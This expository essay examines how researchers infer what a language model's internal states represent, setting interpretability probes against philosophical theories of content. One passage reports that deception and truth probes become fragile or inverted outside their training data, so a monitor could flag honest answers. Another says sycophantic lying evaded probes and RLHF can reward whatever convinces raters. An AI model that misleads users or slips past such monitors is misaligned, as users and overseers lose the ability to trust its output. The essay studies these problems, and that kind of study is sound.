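# Identifying what a neural network's internal states represent from a limited sample of its activity

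## What is a content-bearing state, and what do researchers inspect?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate numerical states. Interpretability researchers study those states and often conclude that one of them represents something. For example, they may conclude that a pattern of numbers inside a game-playing network represents the position of the pieces, or that a pattern inside a language model represents whether the sentence it is processing is true. They typically base the conclusion on a few hundred or a few thousand recorded examples, but it covers every input the network could receive, including kinds that nobody has tried.

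Philosophers say that a state has content if it is about something, as the sentence "Paris is in France" is about a city and a country. A state with content can be wrong. The warmth of a stone carries information about how long the sun has shone on it, but it lacks content in this sense because it cannot be true or false. Whether a neural network's internal states ever have content, and how to tell from a limited sample of its activity, are questions for both statistics and philosophy.

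### From text to activations

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Most current models use a design known as the transformer, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out its workings step by step. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers from a table whose values training has set. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen of them, and every layer makes two additions to each list. An attention block computes one addition from the lists at the same and earlier positions, so that the list over "France" in "Paris is in France" comes to depend on "Paris" as well. A feed-forward block computes the other from the list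 at that position alone. The update is a plain sum, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives in essentially this form:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list at one position after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is what the attention block adds and $f_\ell$ is what the feed-forward block adds. After the last layer, the model rescales the list at the final token and multiplies it by a large matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

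An activation is the list of numbers at one token position after one layer. A ten-token sentence in a forty-layer model produces 400 activations, each with thousands of entries that might begin 0.31, −1.20, 0.05.

Single entries are seldom very informative. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note that individual neurons tend to respond to several kinds of thing at once, so researchers more often look at directions. Five thousand numbers fix a point in a space of five thousand dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. A direction in that space is also a list of five thousand numbers. To score an activation along a direction, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results. With only two entries, for example, the activation (2, 1) scores 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5 along the direction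 (3, −1). Most claims researchers make about what a model represents are ultimately claims about such scores.

### Vehicle, content and the word "feature"

On a map, the lines of ink that stand for roads and rivers are the vehicle, and the layout of the land is the content. The ink can be present when the thing it stands for is not, as when a map shows a bridge that a flood swept away last year. In a neural network, candidate vehicles include a direction in activation space and the activity of a single unit, and candidate contents include "this picture contains a dog" and "Paris is in France".

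Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" both for a part of the network and for the property it represents. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024). In an influential article, Chris Olah and colleagues use the word for parts of the network when they write that early layers "contain features like edge or curve detectors", but for properties of a dog when they describe neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features". In a 2022 paper, Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly use it for properties, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but in places they also apply it to directions in activation space. More recently, Ferrando and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input that humans can interpret, then later use the word for rows in a matrix. It is clearer to use "feature" only for the direction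 or unit inside the network, and "property" for what it represents in the world.

The distinction matters because the two senses correspond to two research questions. The first is what a model represents, for example whether a vision model represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things. The second is which part of the model represents it, for example a single unit or a direction across many units. A researcher may answer the second question well and the first poorly. Using one word for both senses makes this easy to miss, because finding "the dog feature" sounds like an answer to both questions.

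"Representation" causes similar trouble, because many computer scientists apply it to any activation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, proposes "internal state" as the neutral term. In the loosest usage it describes, a state represents anything it reliably depends on, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This usage is harmless for many purposes, but it doesn't allow a state to misrepresent anything, and it doesn't single out one content. For example, the review describes certain cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Their activity correlates with edges in the image, boundaries between objects and small elements of texture, so it would represent all of these at once. Content in the stricter sense requires more than correlation, and philosophers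 disagree about what else it requires.

### Probes, autoencoders and interventions

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on labelled activations to predict a property of the input or output. A successful probe shows that the activations correlate with the property, but Sharkey and colleagues stress that the network may not use that correlation.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few active units out of a large dictionary. Researchers call each unit a latent, partly to avoid confusion over the word "feature".

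An intervention changes an activation while the network is running, so that the researcher can see what changes in the output.

Researchers commonly report how well a probe's scores separate two classes as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUROC of 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards, so reversing the sign of every score would make it perfect.

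### Beliefs, intentions and dispositions

Some of the most ambitious claims about internal states concern what a model believes or intends. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions propositional attitudes because each is an attitude towards a proposition, something that can be true or false or that somebody can bring about. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses the proposition that the house is on fire as an example. A tenant who believes this proposition runs for the door, while an arsonist who intends to make it true buys petrol. If there is no fire, the tenant's belief is mistaken, whereas the arsonist's intention has just not been carried out yet. A researcher who has found a state with the content "the house is on fire" therefore still has to find out which attitude, if any, goes with it.

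Attitudes are also closely connected to dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in certain ways in certain circumstances. A sugar cube is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. Similarly, a woman who believes that the last train leaves at midnight is disposed to look at the clock at half past eleven, to correct a friend who says one o'clock, and to be puzzled by a train at ten past, though most of these occasions never arise. Philosophers disagree over whether the belief is the set of tendencies or an inner state that produces them. On either view, saying that she has the belief implies a good deal about how she would respond in situations that have not happened.

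Deception involves both kinds of attitude. Williams and colleagues report the standard philosophical view that to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to form a false belief, and to lie is to assert something one does not believe.

Safety researchers inspect internal states because a model that misleads its users may produce text with no outward sign of deception, and they hope to detect the deception internally. Results so far warrant caution. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, describes deception probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on clean benchmarks that became fragile when the data shifted, although training on more varied styles of text largely fixed this for new styles. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), truth probes fell to an average of 0.376 outside their training domain, because the truth and the answer prescribed by the task were not separated in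 their training labels. A monitor with such inverted scores would tend to flag honest answers instead of lies.

### A direction for true and false sentences about cities

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) took cities of more than 500,000 people and wrote one true and one false sentence about each, in the form "The city of [city] is in [country]". They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true sentences, so that a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other.

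To choose which activations to read, Marks and Tegmark ran LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, on a prompt that asked whether the sentence "The city of Toronto is in Canada" was true, and stored the activations. They then ran it with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto" and swapped in the stored activations one at a time, recording how far each swap moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". One group of influential activations was at the sentence's last word and full stop, where the model had already processed the whole statement. For this model, they chose the activation over the full stop at layer 15. When they plotted these activations along the two directions of greatest variation, the true sentences visibly separated from the false ones.

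A simplified version of the case is easier to reason about. Suppose that a researcher picks 1,000 cities, writes a true and a false sentence for each, and records the 2,000 activations over the full stops. She averages the 1,000 activations for true sentences, averages the 1,000 for false ones, and subtracts:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

The result is a direction, $\theta$. She scores all 2,000 activations along it, and every true sentence scores higher than every false one, an AUROC of 1. What would justify her calling $\theta$ the model's representation of truth?

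A direction that separates true sentences from false ones in a network's internal states does not necessarily represent truth, because other properties can divide the sentences in the same way. "Paris" appears with "France" in ordinary text more often than with "Peru", so a direction for close association between words could also separate "The city of Paris is in France" from "The city of Paris is in Peru". A direction for probable text might do the same. Marks and Tegmark measured a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of their city sentences and the log probability that the largest LLaMA-2 model assigned to them. Adding "not" helps distinguish truth from these other properties. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false even though its words are still closely associated, and on the negated sentences the correlation between truth and log probability dropped to −0.63.

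The same test showed that in the early layers of the 13B model, the direction that ran from false to true for plain sentences ran from true to false for negated ones. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they lined up. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers track something like close association and that a more abstract property takes over later. If so, a researcher who tested only plain sentences could have found a clean separation at an early layer and mistaken it for a representation of truth.

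### Three steps from a sample to a belief

Suppose that the researcher goes all the way and announces that $\theta$ shows what the model believes. She has then made three inferences:

1. from the 2,000 inspected activations to how $\theta$ behaves on all inputs;
2. from how $\theta$ behaves to what it represents;
3. from what it represents to a belief or an intention.

Generalizing from the sample to all inputs is induction, and it can fail on inputs unlike those in the sample. A researcher can use statistics to estimate how well $\theta$ is likely to do on further city sentences drawn in the same way, but not on Finnish sentences, sentences about chemistry, or falsehoods that the model produces to please a user. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes tests of this kind on a later Meta model, Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the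 other four but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. So the model had a direction that worked across all the domains, but training on the narrower samples had not found it.

No researcher has the score of $\theta$ on every possible input, but even one who did would still have to work out what $\theta$ represents. Suppose that "Sydney is the capital of Australia", which is false but widely believed, scores high. $\theta$ might represent truth, in which case the model is mistaken about Australia, or it might represent what people commonly believe, in which case the high score is correct. The scores are the same on both readings. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their own simple, uncontroversial sentences cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed". Harder sentences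 would distinguish the two, but researchers would still have to decide which high scores to count as errors, which requires a view about what makes a state represent one thing rather than another.

Even if $\theta$ represents truth, the network may not use that representation. Williams and colleagues take up an argument by the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it to produce behaviour that suits its content. *The Truth Was Never Gone* claims that truth can still be decoded from activations, but leaves open whether the model believes or uses what is decoded. Marks and Tegmark did find some evidence of use, since pushing activations along their directions changed whether the model labelled a statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". But this is one kind of behaviour in one kind of prompt, whereas a person's belief that Paris is in France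 affects many kinds of behaviour, such as which phrasebook they pack and which embassy they look for.

Intention is even harder to infer from an internal state. A state that represents "what I am now writing is false" could be active while a model deceives someone, but it could just as well be active while the model writes a short story, plays a part or follows a request to answer a quiz question wrongly.

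## What would make an internal state about one thing rather than another?

Suppose the researcher with the 2,000 city sentences uses her direction $\theta$ to define a state that is "high" when an activation scores above a chosen cut-off and "low" otherwise. In her sample, every true sentence produces a high state and every false one a low state. The sample fits at least three candidates for what a high state represents: that the sentence is true, that people commonly believe it, or that its words often appear together.

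Since the 1970s, philosophers have worked on theories of what would make one of these candidates the right one, mostly for human and animal minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a full theory should explain why a state has any content at all and why it has this content rather than some other. Theorists disagree about whether to look for the answer in the state's causes, its history, its relations to other states, or the world outside the system.

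### Room for error

Anyone who treats content as a real property of a state must allow that the state can misrepresent. A state is a belief that today is sunny only if it would be false on a cloudy day. Similarly, if a high value of an internal state represents that a sentence is true, then a high value for "Sydney is the capital of Australia" misrepresents that sentence as true.

If a high state represents whatever reliably goes with it, it is hard to count any response as a mistake. When the Sydney sentence produces a high state, the researcher finds that high states go with sentences that are "true, or false but widely believed". By that standard, the response to the Sydney sentence was correct. She can make any other apparent mistake correct in the same way, by broadening what the state is taken to represent.

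Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaching her eyes. When she first puts them on, she reaches to the left for a cup that is on the right, and it is natural to say that her visual system misrepresents where the cup is. But her visual states depend on the scene as closely as they did before, so they carry just as much information. Similarly, a researcher could learn as much about truth from $\theta$ if its AUROC were 0 as if it were 1.

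### Informational accounts

Smoke carries information about fire because fire is more probable when there is smoke. In general, a state $s$ carries information about a condition $F$ when learning that the state has occurred changes the probability of the condition:

$$P(F \mid s) \neq P(F)$$

Half of the city sentences are true, so before the researcher looks at an activation the probability that its sentence is true is 0.5. Given a high state, it is 1. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures the overall connection between two variables as mutual information:

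$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

The entropy $H(X)$ measures how uncertain the value of $X$ is, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. The truth of a randomly chosen city sentence has an entropy of one bit, the same as a fair coin flip. Knowing whether the state is high removes all of that uncertainty, so the state carries one bit about truth. It also carries one bit about common belief and one bit about whether the words often appear together, because every sentence in this sample has either all three properties or none of them.

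A wider sample would separate truth from common belief, though perhaps not as the researcher hopes. Suppose she tries 1,000 new sentences, half of them true, and gets 500 high states and 500 low ones. Fifty of the high states come from popular misconceptions, and fifty of the low ones from obscure truths that hardly anybody believes. The state then carries only about 0.53 bits about truth but still a full bit about common belief. If she takes the state to represent the property with which it shares the most mutual information, she will choose common belief, which the state has matched every time. This rule always favours the property that best fits the state's actual behaviour, including its errors.

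Mutual information is also symmetric. Smoke and fire carry the same amount of information about each other, but nobody thinks that a fire represents its smoke. Yetman therefore adds three conditions: the system must be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to the property, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism that produces that behaviour. These conditions exclude many correlations that the system does not use. Yetman leaves open whether language model states that meet the conditions represent the world or only text.

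Fred Dretske, who did the most to develop the informational approach, eventually used a stricter relation than a change in probability. By his definition, a state indicates a condition only if the condition holds and, in suitable background circumstances, has a probability of 1 given the state. A state therefore cannot indicate something that isn't so, and Dretske concluded that representation must be more than indication.

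#### Horses and cows at dusk

The best-known form of the difficulty is Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose horses cause a certain state in a woman's brain, and cows seen at dusk cause it too. We want to say that the state represents horses and that she sometimes mistakes a cow for one. But if a state's causes determine what it represents, why doesn't this one represent "horse or cow at dusk", which would make her right both times?

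The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists other causes that a theory has to exclude. A drug or an electrode might produce the state. The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can make someone think of dogs when no dog is present, without the person making a mistake. Every link in the chain from the animal to the brain, including the image on the retina, is also a cause, so the theory has to explain why the state represents the animal and not the image.

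*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about interpretability, applies the problem to neural networks. An image model might have a direction for horses that also responds to a picture of a cow at night. A researcher who judges by correlation will conclude that the direction represents an odd mixture of things, but it may represent horses and sometimes respond in error.

The chain of causes is especially problematic for $\theta$, because Toronto's location does not act on the network while it processes a sentence about Toronto. The network receives tokens, and its weights reflect what people have written, which reflects, with many exceptions, where Toronto is. A causal theorist who says $\theta$ represents a fact about Toronto has to explain why it represents that fact rather than something about the text.

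One repair is to count only what causes the state under good conditions, such as daylight and a clear view. For $\theta$, good conditions might be short sentences on uncontroversial subjects. But truth and common belief coincide on exactly those sentences, so the restriction does not help us decide which of the two $\theta$ represents. Fodor also argued that the state's content could then just as well be "horse in good light".

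#### Fodor's reply

Fodor's own solution was that a state is about the cause on which all its other causes depend, and which does not depend on them. The woman's state is about horses, since cows at dusk trigger it only because horses do. If horses stopped triggering it, cows would stop too, but if her eyesight improved and cows no longer fooled her, horses would still trigger it. Fodor added that the dependence must hold at a single time. Otherwise, if a dog learned to salivate at a bell because the bell used to come with food, its salivation would mean food.

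On this theory, a high state represents truth if popular falsehoods produce it only because truths do, and common belief if truths produce it only because people commonly believe them. Recorded activations do not show whether truths would still produce the state if popular falsehoods stopped producing it, or the reverse. To test this, the researcher could train a second model on text with popular misconceptions removed, and a third on text in which most writers got the cities wrong. Even this would be indirect evidence, because the theory concerns a dependence within one model at one time, and the experiment compares models trained on different text.

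Fodor's theory also faces objections that are hard to avoid in a neural network. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that an electrode could trigger a brain state whether or not horses did, so the electrode's effect would not depend on horses. Interpretability researchers routinely do the equivalent when they add a multiple of $\theta$ to an activation and get a high state on any sentence they choose. Read strictly, Fodor's condition would then imply that almost no direction in any network has content. Critics have also asked why cows should trigger the state only because horses do. The obvious answer is that the state already means "horse", which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

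### Teleosemantics

Teleosemantic theories explain misrepresentation by the fact that a thing can fail to perform its function. A heart that has stopped, for example, still has the function of pumping blood. On Dretske's later view, a state represents the condition it has the function of indicating. If the state occurs when that condition is absent, it has malfunctioned, but it still represents that condition.

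Most teleosemanticists understand functions historically. Karen Neander defined a trait's function, roughly, as what past instances of the trait did that led natural selection to favour it. Hearts pump and thump, but only pumping helped earlier animals survive, so only pumping is a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many theorists also accept learning as a source of functions, which is more plausible than natural selection for concepts such as "skyscraper".

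Even when we know a state's history, it can be hard to decide between candidate contents. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which in its ancestors' ponds were mostly flies. Ruth Millikan emphasises what the user of the state needs, in this case food. Nicholas Shea similarly looks at what explains why the habit lasted, so a frog that catches something inedible has made an error. Neander puts more weight on what the visual system can tell apart, which suggests that the content is "small, dark and moving" and that a frog snapping at a pellet has seen correctly.

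Fodor doubted that selection could decide such cases. Rabbits that freeze at the sight of dogs, and survive more often as a result, would also freeze at anything that looks like a dog, and that sensitivity is just as useful to them. Millikan and Neander reply that dogs explain the survival, because dogs eat rabbits and mere look-alikes do not. Critics answer that the best explanation might involve predators of a certain kind instead of dogs.

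#### Training as a source of function

Engineers first train a language model by giving it a stretch of text, comparing its probabilities for the next token with the token that follows, and adjusting the weights to make that token more probable. Chatbot developers usually continue with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further changes to the model.

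Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that pretraining and RLHF set different standards of success. Suppose that Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming the capital but succeed at predicting text, because most people would still write "Warsaw". Williams thinks pretraining gives a model the task of producing probable text, whereas RLHF can give it the task of producing true and appropriate answers, since the raters reject some answers for being false.

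If so, a high activation on "Sydney is the capital of Australia" might be working properly in a model that has only learned to predict text and malfunctioning in one that has been through RLHF, even though the activation could be the same in both. But the task of the whole model does not determine the function of each part. Williams describes a model that has to continue a text by somebody with poor geography. It might first use a representation of the real capitals and then adjust the answer away from the truth. One of its parts would then have the function of tracking the facts, even though the model as a whole was only predicting text.

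RLHF does not guarantee that an internal state represents truth. Raters can only penalise falsehoods that they notice, so the training also favours whatever convinces them. Fodor raised a similar problem about learning in general. Suppose a teacher trains a student to respond to dogs and never shows a fox. A fox would have triggered the response during the lessons too, so we need a reason to say that the student learned "dog" rather than "dog or fox". If the reason is that the teacher had dogs in mind, then what the student's state represents depends on what the teacher's state represents, which still needs explaining.

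To apply teleosemantics to $\theta$, a researcher would have to know the training data, what the training rewarded, and how earlier versions of $\theta$ affected the result. This history is easier for developers of neural networks to study than for biologists, because developers can save the weights at intervals and rerun the training with changes. But the network's present activations do not contain this history.

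#### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. This Swampman walks off, greets Davidson's friends and seems to discuss philosophy. He has no history of evolution or learning, so on the standard form of teleosemantics his states have no functions and his thoughts are about nothing. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of colleagues, which found that this case was the most important factor keeping them from accepting the theory. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, attributes the controversy to the theory's consequence that an organism's history affects what its present thoughts are about.

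Suppose that a random number generator happens to produce exactly the weights of a trained language model. The two networks have the same activations on every input, but on the standard teleosemantic theory only the trained one represents anything. Teleosemanticists would therefore expect that activations alone, however many we record, can't show whether $\theta$ has content.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, report Shea's reply that Swampman has no settled content when he first appears but acquires some as he learns from feedback and forms stable patterns of success. They take this to mean that artificial systems could have content without an evolutionary past. The reply applies less well to the random network if nobody changes its weights, because the network would not learn from being used. It might acquire functions if people kept it running because its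 answers were good, though this would be selection only in a very loose sense.

### Structural correspondence

A street map works because the relations between its lines match the relations between the streets. On structural accounts, some internal states represent the world in a similar way. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, discusses two ways to define such a match, and the less demanding of them pairs each internal state $x$ with some thing $f(x)$ so that a relation $R$ between states mirrors a relation $R'$ between things:

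$$R(x_1, x_2) \iff R'(f(x_1), f(x_2))$$

The relations between internal states need not be of the same kind as the relations between the things they represent. In rats, certain brain cells are strongly connected when the places that activate them are next to each other, so connection strength mirrors distance. Two states may also represent the same thing. Mallory used to require a one-to-one pairing but now sees no reason to forbid this redundancy.

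Researchers have found many matches of this kind in language models. Williams describes a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues in which prompts mentioning similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The models had learned from text alone, yet their activations matched human colour perception to a modest but statistically significant degree.

Williams argues that matching something is not enough to represent it, because matches are too easy to find. Distances between patterns in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the asteroids have nothing to do with how the frog catches flies. A match with the world can also be a side effect of a match with something else. If people write about turquoise and navy in ways that reflect how the colours look, a model could mirror the colours just by mirroring the writing.

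Landau and Keren make a related criticism of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Minyoung Huh and colleagues that large models converge on a shared representation of reality. The evidence is that when two inputs produce similar internal states in one model, they increasingly do so in others. Landau and Keren object that this pattern does not show what any of those states represents. They also cite Fabian Gröger and colleagues, who found in 2026 that larger models offer more opportunities for chance matches and that much of the reported agreement disappeared once they corrected for this.

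#### Exploiting a match

Williams holds that a match supplies content only if the system exploits it. First, later processing must be sensitive to the internal relation. If the colours of a person's neurons happened to mirror something in her surroundings, this would not make the colours represent it, because nothing in her brain responds to the colour of a neuron. Second, the system must succeed at its tasks because of the match, so that a closer match would improve its performance.

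There is some evidence that models have the required sensitivity. Jack Merullo and colleagues took a vector that a model added when it turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and inserted it while the model was processing other countries. It pushed the output towards "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. Some attempts raised the right city's ranking without changing the answer, and 37% had no effect. Mallory points out that attention blocks are well suited to using relations, because they compute how closely pairs of activations line up.

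To test whether the match explains success, Williams proposes rearranging a model's activations to fit either real geography or the statistics of text more closely, and seeing which change helps more. Geography and text statistics sometimes diverge, probably in the case of Australia, for example, which writers may mention with Sydney more often than with Canberra. In 2023, Yida Chen and colleagues carried out the geographic half of this experiment, but not the half on text statistics. When they pushed activations away from the positions that fitted a city's real coordinates, two models became much worse at naming its country. They scored the answers against the facts, but on Williams's view the right standard for these models was probable text, since neither had been through RLHF.

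Yetman disagrees that representation should depend on success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but she is still using a map. The example applies less well to neural networks, because the map's makers gave it its content before she misread it, while nobody assigned content to a direction in a network.

The scores from $\theta$ order sentences along a line, which has so little structure that it can mirror almost any ranking. The logical relations between sentences provide more structure to compare. If a high state represents truth, adding "not" should turn high into low, and "Paris is in France and Lima is in Peru" should produce a high state only if both halves do. Common belief has nearly the same structure, but people can believe each of a hundred claims without believing that all hundred are true. The researcher can look for this pattern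 in activations alone. To learn whether the network exploits it, she has to change the activations and know what counts as success. Williams takes the standard of success from the network's training, so this version of the structural account needs the same historical facts as teleosemantics.

### Functional role

A person means "and" by a word if they are ready to infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and cold", and to use the word to join two claims they accept into one. They don't need to be in contact with anything in the world that "and" stands for. Functional-role theorists, such as Ned Block in the 1980s, extend this idea to content in general. On their view, what a state represents depends on what causes it and what it causes, including other states and behaviour.

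On this account, the researcher should ask how a high state affects the rest of the network. If the state represents truth, the model should use the sentence as a premise. For example, a high state on "Sydney is the capital of Australia" should make the model more likely to say that the Australian parliament meets in Sydney. If the state represents common belief, it should instead affect the model's predictions of how most people would answer a quiz question about Australia. Activations from a single layer don't show these effects, but the researcher doesn't need the network's history to find them. The weights determine every causal connection inside the network, so a complete description of them would contain the whole internal role of $\theta$, if anyone could extract it.

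The standard objection is holism. A state's role depends on its connections to other states, whose roles depend on their own connections, so a change anywhere slightly changes the content of every state. Teaching the model one new fact about Ottawa would, strictly speaking, change what $\theta$ represents. Two separately trained models would never share a content, so it would be pointless to ask whether both represent truth. And a researcher who had traced a hundred connections couldn't be sure that the next one wouldn't overturn her conclusion.

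Defenders can say that only some connections matter, but then they need a principle for choosing them. W. V. Quine's attack on the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact persuaded many philosophers that there isn't one. Defenders can also require only that roles be similar, not identical. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied that it is hard to say what makes two roles similar without first identifying some contents they share.

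Functional-role theories also have difficulty explaining how a state can be in error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if a part's role is a subset of its actual dispositions, the part cannot have a role it is unable to perform. If the Sydney sentence regularly produces a high state, that is one of the state's dispositions and so could be part of its role. Some theorists specify the normal role instead, but they then have to explain what makes one pattern of causes normal and another a defect. Saul Kripke's argument about rule-following centers on the same difference between what a system tends to do and what it ought to do.

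A reader's comment on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* suggests a way to identify errors without looking at history. A horse neuron that responds to a cow at night is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions about what a torch would reveal. If the prediction is an even chance of brown fur or black and white patches, the neuron just means "horse or cow at night". This proposal has a problem with language models because they predict text. If writers often call Sydney the capital of Australia, predictions based on the high state will come true, so the proposal would count a common false belief as correct. The proposal also depends on what the predictions are about, so it explains one content in terms of another.

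### Externalism

In the 1970s Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a substance other than water. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and her double on the other planet could have had identical internal states when they thought "water is wet". Putnam argued that the word "water" still referred to a different substance for each of them. Many philosophers drew the same conclusion about thoughts. The view that content depends partly on facts outside the thinker is called externalism.

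In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) defend externalism about AI systems. They imagine that a bank rejects Lucie's mortgage application because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. The bank tells her that the score measures creditworthiness, and she asks what makes it mean that. A diagram of the network's ten layers and roughly 150,000 connections does not answer her question. The score's meaning depends more on the millions of old cases on which engineers trained the network, each with a credit score from a human assessor. With other training data, the same initial network could have learned to estimate political affiliation.

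This example alone doesn't establish externalism. The credit network and the political one would end up with different weights, so someone could still claim that the difference in content lies inside them. The externalist claim that matters for an interpretability researcher is that two networks could have identical weights and still differ in content. For example, the inhabitants of a distant planet might use the names "Paris" and "France" for places of their own and, by coincidence, have produced the same text as we have, letter for letter. If engineers on both planets trained a model in the same way, the two models would have the same weights. An externalist would say that our model's states are about our Paris and theirs are about another city.

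Cappelen and Dever build on Saul Kripke's theory of names, in which people can refer to Aristotle without knowing much about him because they acquired the name through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. They consider existing theories of this kind too narrow because they describe the chains in terms of human speakers, and they look for more abstract versions that could apply to a system with no human intentions. On their account, SmartCredit is connected to credit risk through its causal history.

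Externalism also suggests an answer to the argument that language models cannot represent anything beyond text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a highly intelligent octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. It has never seen a coconut, so it seems unable to think about one, however well it uses the word. An externalist can reply that the islanders have seen coconuts and that the octopus got the word from them, much as we got "Aristotle" from earlier speakers. Critics may doubt that copying patterns is enough to make the octopus's word refer to coconuts.

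For the city sentences, externalism is most useful for explaining which places the model's states are about. It helps less in deciding whether $\theta$ represents truth or common belief. The people who wrote that Paris is in France believed it, and it was true, so the history of the text connects $\theta$ with both. To separate the two, a researcher would have to trace where the text and any training labels came from, and whether the people who produced them were responding to the facts or to each other. Inspecting activations could not replace this, since the two planets' models have identical activations.

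### Egan's deflationary view

Frances Egan doubts that anyone will find a relation that fixes what an internal state represents. Commenting on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, she wrote that neither informational nor teleological theories pick out contents as precise as the ones we ordinarily assume. She has proposed that scientists' talk of content is a gloss, a convenient way of presenting a theory that would be complete without it.

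On Egan's view, as Heemskerk (2025) reconstructs it in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, a full explanation of how a brain area works consists of the mathematical function it computes, the processes that compute it, and the features of the environment that normally accompany its states. Suppose a neuroscientist says that certain cells represent faces. She could have said "face-like shapes" or "two dots above a curved line", since the cells respond to those too. She chooses "faces" because her readers want to know how people recognise faces. Egan argues that content would belong to the theory itself only if scientists needed it to tell one kind of state from another and a natural relation, rather than their convenience, determined it. She thinks neither condition is met.

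Heemskerk accepts these two tests and offers a case meant to pass them. In 2017 Le Chang and Doris Tsao described faces by 25 numbers for shape and 25 for appearance, such as the texture and hue of the skin, and recorded how cells in macaques' brains responded to them. One group of cells mostly tracked shape and another mostly tracked appearance. Both groups performed the same calculation, multiplying the numbers for the face by a fixed list of numbers and adding the results. Heemskerk argues that because the calculation was the same, Chang and Tsao could distinguish the two groups only by what they represented.

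Egan could answer that multiplying by a different list of numbers is a different function. Heemskerk replies that the features of faces explain why each list has the numbers it has, while the mathematics does not. But Egan's explanation already includes facts about which features go with which cells, so this reply does not yet show that she also needs content.

Heemskerk has a stronger argument, about what the brain can recover from its own cells. Imagine a neuron that fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, connected only to cells that treat any rate above 50 as 50. A scientist with an electrode could tell the colours apart even though the rest of the brain could not. Heemskerk therefore limits content to what the system can take in and its later stages can decode, so the researcher's interests no longer settle what a state represents. Chang and Tsao, however, mainly showed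 what they themselves could decode, and Heemskerk agrees that the hypothesis about the brain needs further tests. Heemskerk also concedes that "face" is only a loose description here. If the argument works, the cells represent "shape" in the technical sense that Chang and Tsao defined.

The score along $\theta$ comes from the same calculation that the face cells perform. On Egan's view, the researcher could fully explain the score by describing the multiplication, what later layers do with the result, and how scores correlate with the truth of city sentences. Calling $\theta$ "the truth direction" would help readers, and whether a high score on the Sydney sentence counted as an error would depend on her choice of name. For Heemskerk, the name could be more than a helpful label if later layers decode what $\theta$ carries. The researcher would still have to define the content as narrowly as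 Chang and Tsao defined shape. Her evidence might support only "matches the country listed for this city" and leave "true" as a gloss.

Recorded activations provide at most part of the evidence that each account requires:

| Account | What fixes content | What a researcher must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | The condition that the state makes more probable, or certain | How often the state occurs with each candidate, across all kinds of input; several candidates may still fit |
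| Asymmetric dependence | The cause on which all the other causes depend | What would happen to each causal link if another one broke |
| Teleosemantic | What selection or training favoured the state for doing | The training data, what the training rewarded, and how the state affected the result |
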